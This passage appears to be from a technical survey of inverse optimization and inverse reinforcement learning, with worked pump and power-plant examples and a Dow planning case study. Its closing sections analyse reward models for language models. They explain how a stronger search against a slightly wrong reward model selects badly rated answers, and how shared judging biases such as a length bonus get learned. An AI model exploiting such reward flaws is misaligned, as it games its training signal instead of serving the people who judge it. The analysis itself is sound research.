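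That effect was modest. With ten signal and ten decision components, the average gap on new data fell from 0.14 to 0.12, and with fifty of each it fell from 0.62 to 0.54. The average squared distance between predicted and actual decisions fell from 0.61 to 0.56 in the smaller problem and stayed at 1.4 in the larger one. The distances are the fairer measure, since the penalty favours small costs and small costs produce small gaps. The robust method also predicted better than the distance method on the problems the distance method could solve, which had at most ten observations. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues conclude that adding robustness may help more than minimizing the loss one cares about.

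They then made the test decisions as imperfect as the training decisions and fitted the bounded rationality loss with the correct $\delta$. The first-order method, which does not use $\delta$, did at least as well on the distance measure in 24 of 25 problem sizes, though the margins were small. In the largest problem, its error was 1.5, against 1.6 for the robust method. One likely reason is that the test compares each imperfect decision with an exact optimum of the learned objective, whereas the bounded rationality loss treats every decision within $\delta$ of the optimum as equally well explained. That makes the loss better suited to forecasting a range of decisions than a single one.

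In the second experiment, a consumer buys up to five units of each of ten products, and the candidate objectives are quadratic. The table gives the average squared distance between predicted and optimal purchases.

| Source of misfit | First-order | Plain gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal but allowed purchases | 1.3 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Recording errors of up to 0.1 per product | 0.63 | unbounded | 0.24 |
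| True utility not quadratic | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

In the first row, most of the improvement comes from replacing the first-order loss with the gap, and robustness adds a little more. In the second row, robustness is essential. Recording errors can make recorded purchases negative, and the gap of an impossible purchase can be negative. If the consumer never buys a product and its recorded purchases average slightly below zero, a candidate objective that penalizes the product more heavily always has a smaller average gap, without limit. The robust method avoids this because its worst case includes only allowed purchases, whose gaps are never negative.

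### Advice that improves on the record

An analyst who wants to give good advice doesn't need to reproduce the operator's waste. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, looks for weights $\theta\ge0$ whose best decision is at least as good as the observed one in every component. If smaller is better in each component, the loss is

$$\ell^{\text{out}}_\theta(\hat x,u)=\min_{x\in X(u),\;x\le\hat x}\theta\cdot x\;-\;\min_{x\in X(u)}\theta\cdot x.$$

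The first minimum is taken only over decisions that use no more of anything than $\hat x$ does. Since $\hat x$ is one of these decisions, the loss never exceeds the suboptimality gap. The loss is zero exactly when one of these decisions is optimal.

The plan $(6,4)$ uses less of plant 2 than the wasteful plan $(6,5)$ and the same amount of plant 1. The loss for $(6,5)$ is therefore zero when $\theta_1\le\theta_2$ and $3(\theta_1-\theta_2)$ otherwise. Apart from the tie, every perfect fit now ranks the plants correctly and leads to the recommendation $(6,4)$. The analyst can be sure, without knowing $\theta^*$, that this plan is no worse than the observed one, as long as the components include everything the operator cares about. This is because a decision that is no worse in any component costs no more under every nonnegative $\theta$. Spare capacity is not one of the components here, so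 if the extra unit is a reserve, following the recommendation gives it up.

The outperformance loss has no advantage over the plain gap when the operator makes a bad trade-off without wasting anything. No allowed plan other than $(2,8)$ uses at most 2 units of plant 1 and at most 8 of plant 2, so the two losses are equal for $(2,8)$, and the nine-to-one record again gives equal costs. Kitaoka also proves that, for feasible sets with a certain exchange property and weights that sum to 1, equal weights always have zero loss, so the loss can't distinguish them from the true weights. If decisions tie under equal weights, the solver may return a decision that doesn't improve on the record.

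Evaluating the loss takes two forward solves, one with the extra condition $x\le\hat x$, so the loss works for integer decisions, but it is not convex in $\theta$. One of Kitaoka's algorithms alternately replaces each observed decision with the best decision that is at least as good in every component, and fits $\theta$ to the replacements by minimizing the plain gap. The algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, though possibly at a local minimum.

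Kitaoka compared the new loss with the plain gap on five problems, using three optimization methods for each, and measured the total amount by which the components of the predicted decision fell short of those of the observed one. The new loss did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The largest difference was in a knapsack problem, where a person fills a limited space with items and more of each item is better. To produce the observed choices, Kitaoka took optimal ones and removed one unit of each item with a probability of 20%. With the simplest optimization method and 20 kinds of items, the new loss eliminated every shortfall in 98% of runs, compared with 16% for the plain gap. With 100 kinds of items, the figures were 76% and 0%.

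The new loss did worse in only one case, also on the knapsack problem, and Kitaoka suspects the optimizer ran out of time there. In tests based on the papers researchers cited, the new loss had the smaller shortfall in 92 of 100 runs on one citation network and 81 of 100 on another, again with the simplest optimizer.

These results favour the new loss partly because the score measures what the loss is designed to reduce. Kitaoka also computed the score on the observations used for fitting, using the best weights each method had visited. A theoretical bound applies to new signals if the learned weights give a unique decision that matches or beats every observed one. With 10 weights, 1,000 observations and at most three decisions that the solver can return for each signal, the chance of failing on a new signal is at most 26%, at 95% confidence. The comparable bound for exact data was 2.6%.

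Advice can also aim to change as little as possible. Ahmadi and colleagues use survey data on the diets of women with hypertension and diabetes or prediabetes. For each woman, their method finds the diet closest to her average reported intake that stays within a set of nutrient limits. Such a diet may be easier to adopt than one computed from general weights. But the method treats every departure from the limits as noise, although some departures surely reflect what the woman likes to eat.

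### A set of objectives instead of one

A single estimate hides how little the data may reveal about the objective. *Conformal inverse optimization*, which Lin, Delage and Chan proposed in 2024, instead produces a set of objectives. As *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* describes it, the method then uses this set in a robust optimization problem, which looks for a decision that performs acceptably under every objective in the set:

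$$\min_{x\in X(u)}\ \max_{\theta\in C}\ f_\theta(x,u).$$

Conformal methods use held-out data to choose the size of a set. Here, the analyst can enlarge $C$ until it contains an explanation for, say, 90% of the held-out decisions.

Suppose the two plants' costs sum to 1 and $\theta_1$ lies between 0.3 and 0.48. Plant 1 is cheaper throughout this range, so the best plan is $(6,4)$. If the range extends to 0.6, $(6,4)$ could cost as much as 5.2 and $(2,8)$ as much as 6.2. The plan $(5,5)$ always costs 5, so the robust step recommends it. A single estimate would lead to that plan only if it made the two plants' costs equal. The plan protects the operator against the worst case but gives up some savings whichever plant turns out to be cheaper.

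The Bayesian paper takes a different approach and models how the observed decisions arose. It starts with a prior distribution over $\theta$ and uses the data to update it. The paper offers two models of the misfit:

- With *decision-space error*, the person chooses optimally and noise then distorts the record, as with a faulty meter.
- With *objective-space error*, the person's cost vector is randomly disturbed each time, and they choose optimally under the disturbed costs.

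The second model describes an operator who misjudges the costs each morning. Suppose the operator perceives the advantage of plant 1 as its true value $d$ plus a normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and runs plant 1 at full capacity whenever the perceived advantage is positive. If this happens on 90% of days, $d$ is about $1.28\sigma$. We can now use the nine-to-one record to estimate the advantage relative to the size of the misjudgments, though not in money. This model can't explain the wasteful plan $(6,5)$, because no positive costs make that plan optimal.

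For decision-space error, the algorithm repeatedly proposes a small random change to $\theta$ and solves the forward problem for every observed signal. With a uniform prior and symmetric proposals, it always accepts the change if the data become more probable, and otherwise accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old. After a warm-up period, the accepted values approximate the updated distribution. If the log contains only noisy readings of $(6,4)$, that distribution is flat over all costs that make plant 1 cheaper, so an analyst can see that the data haven't narrowed the range any further.

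For objective-space error, the algorithm first solves one inverse problem per observation to find a disturbed cost vector that explains it, so the repeated random steps need no solver. However, many cost vectors explain a corner decision, and the result depends on which one the inverse problem returns. The paper proves that the exact updated distribution concentrates on $\theta^*$ when the signals vary enough, but the theorem doesn't cover the shortcut of using one cost vector per observation.

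Across 40 simulation settings with 20 unknown costs, regions meant to contain the true costs 95% of the time did so in 93% to 99% of repetitions. For linear constraints and the lower level of decision noise, the typical angular uncertainty fell from 43 degrees with 50 observations to 3 degrees with 1,000. The run with 1,000 observations took almost 23 hours, while the shortcut for objective-space error took 11 minutes for the same number. In every test, the algorithm assumed the same kind of error that had generated the data, so the coverage figures don't measure how well the regions perform when an analyst assumes the wrong kind.

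### When the constraints are wrong

The analyst may also be wrong about which decisions are possible. If the operator must keep one unit in reserve, the true requirement is at least 11 units. The plan $(6,5)$ is then optimal whenever $\theta_1\le\theta_2$, and an analyst who uses the right constraint learns the correct ranking of the costs from it. If the analyst leaves out the reserve, the plan is optimal only when both costs are zero. Observing the operator at different levels of demand helps distinguish a reserve rule from carelessness, because the rule would produce the same surplus every day.

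*Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* extends two of the standard losses to unknown constraints. The extended suboptimality loss combines how far the observed decision violates the candidate constraints with how much its objective value exceeds that of the best decision they allow. The distance loss is unchanged, except that the nearest optimal decision now also depends on the candidate constraints. Both losses are zero exactly when the observed decision is optimal under the candidate objective and constraints.

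In principle, an analyst could learn the objective and constraints together, but this adds a new kind of degenerate solution. If the candidate constraints can shrink the feasible set to the observed decision alone, that decision is optimal under every objective. The paper's method avoids the problem by assuming the objective is known and learning only the constraints. It starts from a simple shape, such as a simplex or a ball, and learns how to stretch, rotate and shift it for each signal. The fitting problem is usually nonconvex because it multiplies the unknown stretching by an unknown position within the shape.

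The paper gives an example in which learning the wrong part of the model fails. Two generators must together supply one unit, and their unit costs are $s$ and $1-s$. The cheaper one supplies everything, so output jumps from one generator to the other at $s=0.5$. With a quadratic cost, the modeled outputs change gradually with $s$, and no choice of weights produces the jump. The method that learns the feasible set reproduces it exactly.

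For integer programs, Kitaoka bounded the expected suboptimality gap of methods that learn the objective and the constraints together. The bound shrinks like $\sqrt{d/N}$ for $d$ weights and $N$ observations, but it assumes the observed decisions are optimal.

### Planners at a chemical plant

In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the objective of human planners at a Dow plant. The plant makes eight products on a single unit in a fixed order, and the planners decide how long each run should last. The data were 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods. Several planners had made these plans, but Dixit and colleagues treated the planners as one decision maker.

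Dixit and colleagues used an interview with a planner to list possible goals, then built an objective with seven terms: the cost of holding inventory, four penalties for having too much or too little stock at the start or end of a run, and penalties for irregular production cycles and idle time. They learned the weights from 50 plans by minimizing the suboptimality gap with a cutting-plane method, and tested the predictions on the other 20. A model with holding costs alone predicted much lower inventories than the planners kept. The seven-term model was the most accurate of the three they first compared.

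The learned weight on holding costs was zero. Penalties for too little stock were much larger than those for too much, and regular cycles also mattered. Dixit and colleagues turned such findings into 11 hypotheses and presented them to an expert planner, who confirmed nine. For example, the planner said that nobody computes holding costs when making a plan.

The planner rejected two hypotheses drawn from the weights. The first was that planners trade idle time against stock levels. According to the planner, they almost never leave the plant idle on purpose. The past plans contained a few short gaps whose cause nobody knew, and a heavy penalty on idle time would have made those plans look bad. Suboptimal decisions commonly pull the fitted weights toward a compromise in this way. The second hypothesis was that planners care more about stock at the end of a run than at the start. When Dixit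 and colleagues allowed the weights to change over the planning horizon, the order reversed and agreed with the planner.

That more flexible model shows how hard it is to separate preferences from carelessness. Predictions were worse for later periods, and the planner explained that planners will revise that part of a plan before it takes effect, so it isn't worth optimizing. Weights that vary over time can fit this lack of care as if it were a change in goals. The planner did confirm that two of the changes were real: avoiding low stock matters more early on, and regular cycles matter more later.

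The study is useful evidence that the method can work with messy industrial decisions and only 50 examples. The evidence that the method recovered the planners' goals is weaker, because it rests on one person's agreement with general statements, some of which would be true of most plants. Nobody used the learned objective to run the plant, so its value for recommending plans is untested.

A final extension gave each product its own weights. The planner agreed that some products matter more than others, but Dixit and colleagues never learned whether the products with the largest weights were the ones that mattered most. They point out that a large penalty for low stock could also mean that forecasts for that product are consistently too low. In that case, a planning tool with the learned weights would keep building extra stock even after someone corrected the forecasts.

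## Reward learning as inverse optimization

Planning production at a chemical plant takes a sequence of decisions, and each one changes the stock available for the next. *Reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning, trains systems to make such sequences by giving them a numerical reward for good outcomes. When nobody can write down a suitable reward, *inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer one from an expert's behaviour. Junca and Leiva (2025) point out in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* that this is the same problem as inverse optimization, although few researchers have studied the connection. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so the earlier losses apply once the expert's task is written as a forward problem.

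### Visit frequencies as the decision

The standard model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a cost $c(s,a)$ for taking an action in a state, and probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of the next state $s'$, which depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. A cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ now denotes a discount factor between 0 and 1.

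The total cost is a complicated function of the policy, because each choice affects which states come later. It becomes linear if the decision variable is how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Let $x(s,a)$ be this frequency, with a visit at step $t$ weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ so that all frequencies sum to 1. If $\nu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, the forward problem is

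$$\min_{x\ge0}\ \sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\nu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

Each constraint requires visits to a state to equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. Any frequencies that satisfy the constraints correspond to a policy that takes actions in each state in proportion to their frequencies.

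Suppose a workshop has a pump that is either sound or worn. Running a sound pump for a week wears it out, and running a worn pump leaves it worn. The operator can instead spend a week repairing a worn pump, which makes it sound again. The pump starts sound, and $\gamma=\tfrac12$.

| Policy | Run sound pump | Run worn pump | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never repair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always repair | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

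Every other policy gives a weighted average of these two rows, so the feasible set is a line segment. If running a sound pump costs nothing and the other two actions cost 2 each, never repairing costs 1 and always repairing costs 2/3.

### Dual prices as values

The dual of this program has one price $V(s)$ for each state, and requires

$$V(s)\ \le\ c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

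These are the *Bellman inequalities* of reinforcement learning. The largest $V$ that satisfies them gives the lowest total cost achievable from each state $s$ onward. For this $V$, the slack in an inequality, $D(s,a)$, is the extra cost of taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. By complementary slackness, an optimal policy takes only actions with $D(s,a)=0$.

Junca and Leiva relax this last condition to allow for an imperfect expert. If $\hat x$ contains the expert's visit frequencies, the total violation is

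$$\sum_{s,a}\hat x(s,a)\,D(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,\hat x(s,a)-\min_x\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a),$$

which is the suboptimality gap. In terms of rewards, it is the best achievable value minus the expert's value, both under the learned reward. With the costs above, $V$ is 4/3 for a sound pump and 8/3 for a worn one, so running a worn pump has a slack of 2/3. An operator who never repairs does this half the time and has a gap of 1/3, which matches the difference between 1 and 2/3.

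The gap requires every Bellman inequality to hold and adds up the slack for the actions the expert took. A KKT residual loss also allows violations of these inequalities but penalizes them. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) extends the exact characterization to problems with continuous states and actions.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterized all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) notes that Ng and Russell's linear program comes from dynamic programming and differs from the inverse program based on duality. Ng and Russell require the expert's action to be optimal in every state, while the inverse program checks only the states that the expert reaches. The two conditions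 are equivalent if the process can start in any state.

### More ways to explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell also needed to exclude the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal. According to Chan and colleagues, Ng and Russell's program maximizes the total advantage of the expert's actions over the next-best ones, minus a penalty on the size of the reward.

Other ambiguities are harder to remove. The balance constraints are equalities, so some nonzero costs add up to the same total for every policy, just as equal unit costs did when the two power plants had to produce exactly 10 units. Chan and colleagues cite the general result: for any function $\Phi$ of the state, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ doesn't change which policies are optimal. The same holds for costs. With $\Phi=0$ for a sound pump and $-4$ for a worn one, the pump's costs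 change as follows:

| Costs | Run sound pump | Run worn pump | Repair | Never repair, total | Always repair, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Shifted | −2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2/3 |

No record of the operator's choices in this workshop can distinguish the two rows, but an analyst who knows that running a pump in good condition costs nothing can rule out the second.

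### Matching the expert without finding the reward

If the aim is only to do as well as the expert, the analyst may not need to resolve these ambiguities. *Apprenticeship learning* looks for a policy that compares well with the expert's under every candidate cost in a set $C$:

$$\min_x\ \max_{c\in C}\ c\cdot(x-\hat x).$$

If $C$ is closed, bounded and convex, the minimum and maximum can be swapped by duality, and the value is then minus the smallest gap of any candidate. The resulting policy's cost is therefore lower than the expert's by at least that gap under every cost in $C$, including the true one if $C$ contains it. Suppose the analyst knows that a sound pump costs nothing to run, that the other two costs add up to 4, and that a repair costs no more than running a worn pump. For an operator who never repairs, the smallest gap is 1/3, so always repairing saves at least 1/3 whatever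 the exact costs. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, by Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), formulated this kind of learning as a linear program.

Junca and Leiva minimize the gap plus $\alpha$ times the squared distance from a prior guess at the costs. Their set $C$ contains every cost between −1 and 1, so without the prior, a cost of zero would fit perfectly. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a target accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the prior raises their bound on the number of steps from order $SA\log(SA)/\varepsilon^2$ to order $\alpha^2S^3A^2/\varepsilon^2$ when the latter is larger.

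### Margins and entropy

Maximum margin planning adds a margin to the gap. In *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich learn costs under which the optimal policy imitates the expert's, treating each policy as a possible answer in a structured prediction problem. The expert's policy must cost less than every alternative by an amount that grows with how much the two disagree. If the disagreement is a sum over states and actions, the worst alternative can be found, as it was for routes, by solving an ordinary decision process with a margin $m$ subtracted from the cost of each action the expert avoided. For an operator who always repairs, costs of 0, 2 and 2 meet this requirement for any $m$ up to 2/3, which is the slack of running a worn pump.

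Mistakes and near-ties can make such a margin impossible. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a state-by-state version in which each action has its own slack variable for a missed margin. This version is a convex quadratic program.

Maximum entropy methods minimize a smoothed version of the gap between the expert's cost and the minimum cost. The smoothed forward problem minimizes the expected cost minus $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices among actions. The optimal policy then takes every action with some probability, and takes lower-cost actions more often. Averaged over the expert's visits, $-\lambda$ times the log-probability of the expert's actions equals the expert's cost minus the smoothed minimum. Maximizing the likelihood of the expert's actions therefore minimizes a Fenchel-Young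 loss with entropy as the smoothing term.

When the next state is partly random, this equivalence holds only if the entropy covers the expert's choices and not the randomness of the environment. Otherwise, the model treats good luck as the expert's choice. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that minimizing a smoothed gap gives exactly the rewards under which the expert solves the smoothed problem, provided that at least one such reward is among the candidates. Under entropy smoothing, no such reward exists for an operator who always repairs, because every finite cost leaves some probability of running the worn pump. The fit keeps improving as the cost difference grows without limit.

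### One preference between two answers

Training data for language models often consist of comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same question and prefers $a$ to $b$. The forward problem is to pick the answer with the higher reward, so the plain gap is

$$\max(r_a,r_b)-r_a=\max(0,\,r_b-r_a).$$

A reward that gives all answers the same score has a gap of zero on every comparison.

For the smoothed version with $\lambda=1$, let $p$ be the probability of choosing $a$. The highest value of expected reward plus entropy is

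$$\max_p\big[p\,r_a+(1-p)\,r_b-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)\big]=\log\big(e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}\big).$$

A definite choice of $a$ has zero entropy and earns $r_a$, so its smoothed gap is

$$\log\big(e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}\big)-r_a=\log\big(1+e^{\,r_b-r_a}\big).$$

This is the logistic loss, which developers commonly use to train *reward models*, the neural networks that score a language model's answers. It is also the negative log-likelihood of the choice under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reviews the wider practice of fitting neural reward models to human data as a form of inverse reinforcement learning.

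Suppose many people compare the same two answers. The table shows the best-fitting reward difference $r_a-r_b$ for the plain gap, a margin loss $\max(0,\,1+r_b-r_a)$, and the logistic loss.

| Share who prefer $a$ | Plain gap | Margin of 1 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 or more | 1 or more | no finite best fit |
| 90% | 0 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 70% | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 to 1 | 0 |

The plain gap fails here for the same reason it failed on the record of nine plans against one. The logistic loss uses the size of the majority and, unlike quadratic smoothing, has no built-in preference for either answer. But the reward difference it learns measures how much people agree, which may have little to do with how much better the answer is. If everyone considers one answer slightly better, the logistic loss still pushes the two rewards as far apart as the training procedure allows.

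*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the logistic loss can reverse a ranking. In its example, people always prefer answer 3 to answer 2 and answer 2 to answer 1. The data contain many comparisons of answers 1 and 2, a few of answers 2 and 3, and none of answers 1 and 3. The three rewards must sum to zero and form a vector of length at most 1. Separating answers 1 and 2 uses up most of that length, so the fit ranks answer 2 above answer 3. Kim and colleagues prove this when comparisons of answers 1 and 2 are about 40 times as common as comparisons of answers 2 and 3, but a direct calculation shows that 4.5 times is enough. Without the limit on length, the likelihood would keep rising as both differences grew, and any nearly perfect fit would rank all three answers correctly.

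Their alternative turns each preference for $a$ over $b$ into a linear constraint, $r_b-r_a\le\varepsilon_r$. With $\varepsilon_r=0$, equal rewards satisfy every constraint, so the method needs a negative $\varepsilon_r$, which acts as a margin. Kim and colleagues use $-0.01$ in their simulation. This works when people are consistent, but if two people disagree about the same pair, no reward satisfies both constraints. A solution then requires $\varepsilon_r\ge 0$, which again allows all rewards to be equal.

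### Learning rewards from imperfect demonstrations

Kim and colleagues (2024) also treat the case where the analyst has only recorded trajectories and must estimate the transition probabilities from them. They loosen the balance constraints to allow for sampling error and cap the expert's gap at a small value. With $N$ long trajectories and a suitably small cap, every reward in the set makes the expert optimal to within an error of order $\sqrt{SA/N}$ among policies that stay reasonably close to the recorded behaviour. To avoid the zero reward, which is always in the set, they pick the reward that gives the expert the largest advantage over a policy that acts at random.

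The simulations used 10 states and two actions, with a true reward of 1.0 for one action and 0.9 for the other. The expert chose the better action only 52% of the time. This behavior is exactly optimal only if the two actions tie, so the choice of reward within the set has to break the tie. In 200 repetitions for each sample size, policies from the linear programs generally matched the optimal visit frequencies more closely than those from a maximum-likelihood method, and adding preference data improved the match further. This comparison measures decision error, but true regret was small for every method because always taking the worse action would lose only 10% of the reward.

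Often no single demonstrator is good at the whole task. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume a known limit on how far each demonstrator is from optimal, much like the $\delta$ of the bounded rationality loss, and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its limit. A reward that overvalues one demonstrator's mistakes can then be ruled out because it undervalues another demonstrator's skill. They prove that enough varied demonstrators can identify the right set of rewards, even if each of them is far from optimal.

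In their first experiment, demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one portal and contributed 100 trajectories. The table shows scores averaged over 20 random maps, and lower scores are better.

| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy hardly improved because it rewards whatever the demonstrators did most often, and most of them walked past each portal. The score measures how far the truly best policy falls short of the optimum under the learned reward, so a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero. The selection rule excludes constant rewards, so the improvement probably reflects real learning, but the experiment doesn't measure the true regret of a traveller who follows the learned reward.

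The second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as addition and division. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool correctly. The model learned to score actions from a loss that penalizes both excess gaps and violated Bellman inequalities, so it is related to the KKT residual loss. Kim and colleagues (2026) then tested how often the model scored the correct response above one with at most one wrong call. The rate rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with all five, averaged over 10 runs. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

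This result is encouraging for learning from partial skills, though the task was artificial and the test covered only ranking. Kim and colleagues avoided training a policy on the learned scores because errors in that training would have made the comparison less clear. Nobody has therefore checked whether the scores would produce correct tool calls when a policy searches for the highest-scoring response.

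### Using the gap when the reward is known

Dimanidis, Ok and Mohajerin Esfahani (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization*, use the suboptimality gap to train a fast controller from old recordings when the cost is already known. For each recording, they calculate what the controller should have done, given disturbances that became known only later. They then fit a quadratic function whose minimizer reproduces these improved actions. A lower bound on the function's curvature rules out the zero function and ensures that the minimizer is unique.

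With 3,000 samples, this method reached lower costs on a simulated drone in an unknown wind than a standard offline method, which needed about ten times as many samples to match it. On two simulated walking robots, Dimanidis and colleagues left out the improvement step and imitated the recorded actions directly. The next table gives the average score after the last round of training (higher is better). The last column shows the range across five established methods.

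| Robot and samples | Recorded behaviour | Inverse optimization | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 5,000 | 47.2 | 45.9 | 4.1 to 50.9 |
| Hopper, 1 million | 44.3 | 51.7 | 59.1 to 84.7 |
| Walker, 10,000 | 65.9 | 42.2 | 1.1 to 54.4 |
| Walker, 1 million | 62.1 | 71.8 | 81.1 to 85.4 |

The paper claims state-of-the-art performance with little data, but other methods scored higher in both small-data tests, even when each method was judged by its best round instead of its last. With the full data, inverse optimization scored lowest. Its advantage is that it is smaller and faster to train. For the walker, it had 9,390 parameters, while the others had between about 216,000 and 1.3 million, and a round of training took 1.2 seconds instead of at least 96. Unlike the language-model test, this experiment used the simulator's own reward to measure how well the learned controllers acted.

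### Known constraints and the right noise

Reward learning only partly meets the premises behind the guarantees of inverse optimization. One premise is that the analyst knows which decisions were possible. Comparisons satisfy this almost perfectly, since the person can choose only between the two answers on the screen. It is harder to know what was possible in a demonstration. If the pump's operator never repairs it, an analyst who believes repairs are possible concludes that a repair costs at least 1.5 times as much as running a worn pump for a week, but the workshop may have no spare parts. Similarly, someone who writes an answer without a proof may dislike proofs or may have been unable to find one.

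The logistic loss also assumes that people make independent errors, often when two answers are almost equally good and rarely when they are far apart in quality. Shared errors don't cancel out, so if everyone judges long answers as though they were half a point better, the reward model learns this bonus as part of the reward, and more data only makes the estimate of the bonus more precise. The same problem arises with an operator whose mistakes are all feasible plans and mostly go in one direction.

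### New conditions

In most of the earlier examples, the learner used the objective for the same kind of decision it was learned from. Reward learning often aims for an objective that is useful beyond those decisions. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a learned reward as transferable, meaning that another agent can use it unchanged in the same environment and as a useful starting point in a slightly different one.

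In the pump example, a slight difference is enough to cause a wrong decision. Suppose the workshop changes suppliers, and each repair now succeeds only half the time. Under the original costs, always repairing costs 0.8 and never repairing costs 1. The shifted costs explained the operator's behaviour equally well, but the shift that cancelled out at the old repair success rate doesn't cancel out at the new one, and never repairing now looks cheaper. A manager who acts on the shifted costs incurs a true regret of 0.2.

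A single observation from the new workshop might help, although more demonstrations from the old one would not. If the operator keeps repairing in the new workshop, the analyst can reject the shifted costs. Knowing the cost of any one action also helps, as does restricting the candidate rewards to a set that excludes such shifts.

### Harder optimization

Even in the same environment, a learned reward may be used in a much more thorough search than the one that produced the data. Inverse optimization typically assumes that the expert searched the whole feasible set, and the learner then searches the same set. When a reward is learned from comparisons, however, a person picks the better of two answers, and a language model trained on that reward can then explore an enormous number of answers.

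Suppose the true rewards of ordinary answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores these answers correctly. One answer in a thousand has a true reward of −10, but the model gives it a score of 2. The model's ranking still matches an accurate judge's on 99.8% of random pairs. However, if several answers are drawn and the one with the highest score is kept, a bad answer will be selected whenever the draw includes one.

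| Answers drawn | Chance of drawing a bad one | Average true reward of the answer kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 10% | −0.06 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −6.0 |

The result improves as the search becomes more thorough, but only up to a point, after which it gets much worse. Accuracy on random pairs does not predict this decline, because it is measured on the answers people happened to compare, not on the ones the search selects.

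The subgradient method for the gap partly protects against this, because it predicts an overvalued decision and the next update lowers that decision's value. Ordinary reward-model training never searches for such decisions. The loss used by Kim and colleagues (2026) likewise checks the Bellman inequalities only for actions in the data, so the scores of other actions are unconstrained.

The online guarantees show what full protection would require. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a hospital resident who proposes a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the senior physician chose. The available treatments can change from patient to patient, but the physician always judges them by the same criterion and chooses one at least as good as the resident's proposal. Under these conditions, the total regret stays bounded. For a language model, someone would have to look at its latest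 answers and choose ones at least as good, which becomes difficult when people can't recognize a bad answer.

In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) repeatedly refit the reward model during training, using the part of a fixed preference data set that best matches the language model's current outputs. This gave better alignment and faster convergence than using a reward model that didn't match the current language model. However, the preferences were all collected in advance, so an answer unlike any in the data set still receives no human judgement.

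### Measuring errors by their regret

Measuring a learned reward by regret leaves out differences that don't affect the decision. The two sets of pump costs are 4.9 apart in straight-line distance, but the regret of using one for the other is zero in the old workshop and 0.2 in the new one. Regret also weights rare errors by how much they affect the decision. In the example with the bad answers, the same reward model gives zero regret with one draw and about 7 with a thousand. A single number for a reward model's quality is therefore incomplete without the environment and how hard the policy will search.

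Computing this regret requires the true reward. A simulator supplies it for walking robots, but nothing comparable exists for human preferences about answers, and held-out comparisons measure only decision error on pairs. Developers can still ask people to compare the optimized model's answers with those of an earlier model. This tests the decisions that the search produces and can reveal that more training has made them worse, but not by how much. It also misses any flaws that the people comparing the answers fail to notice.
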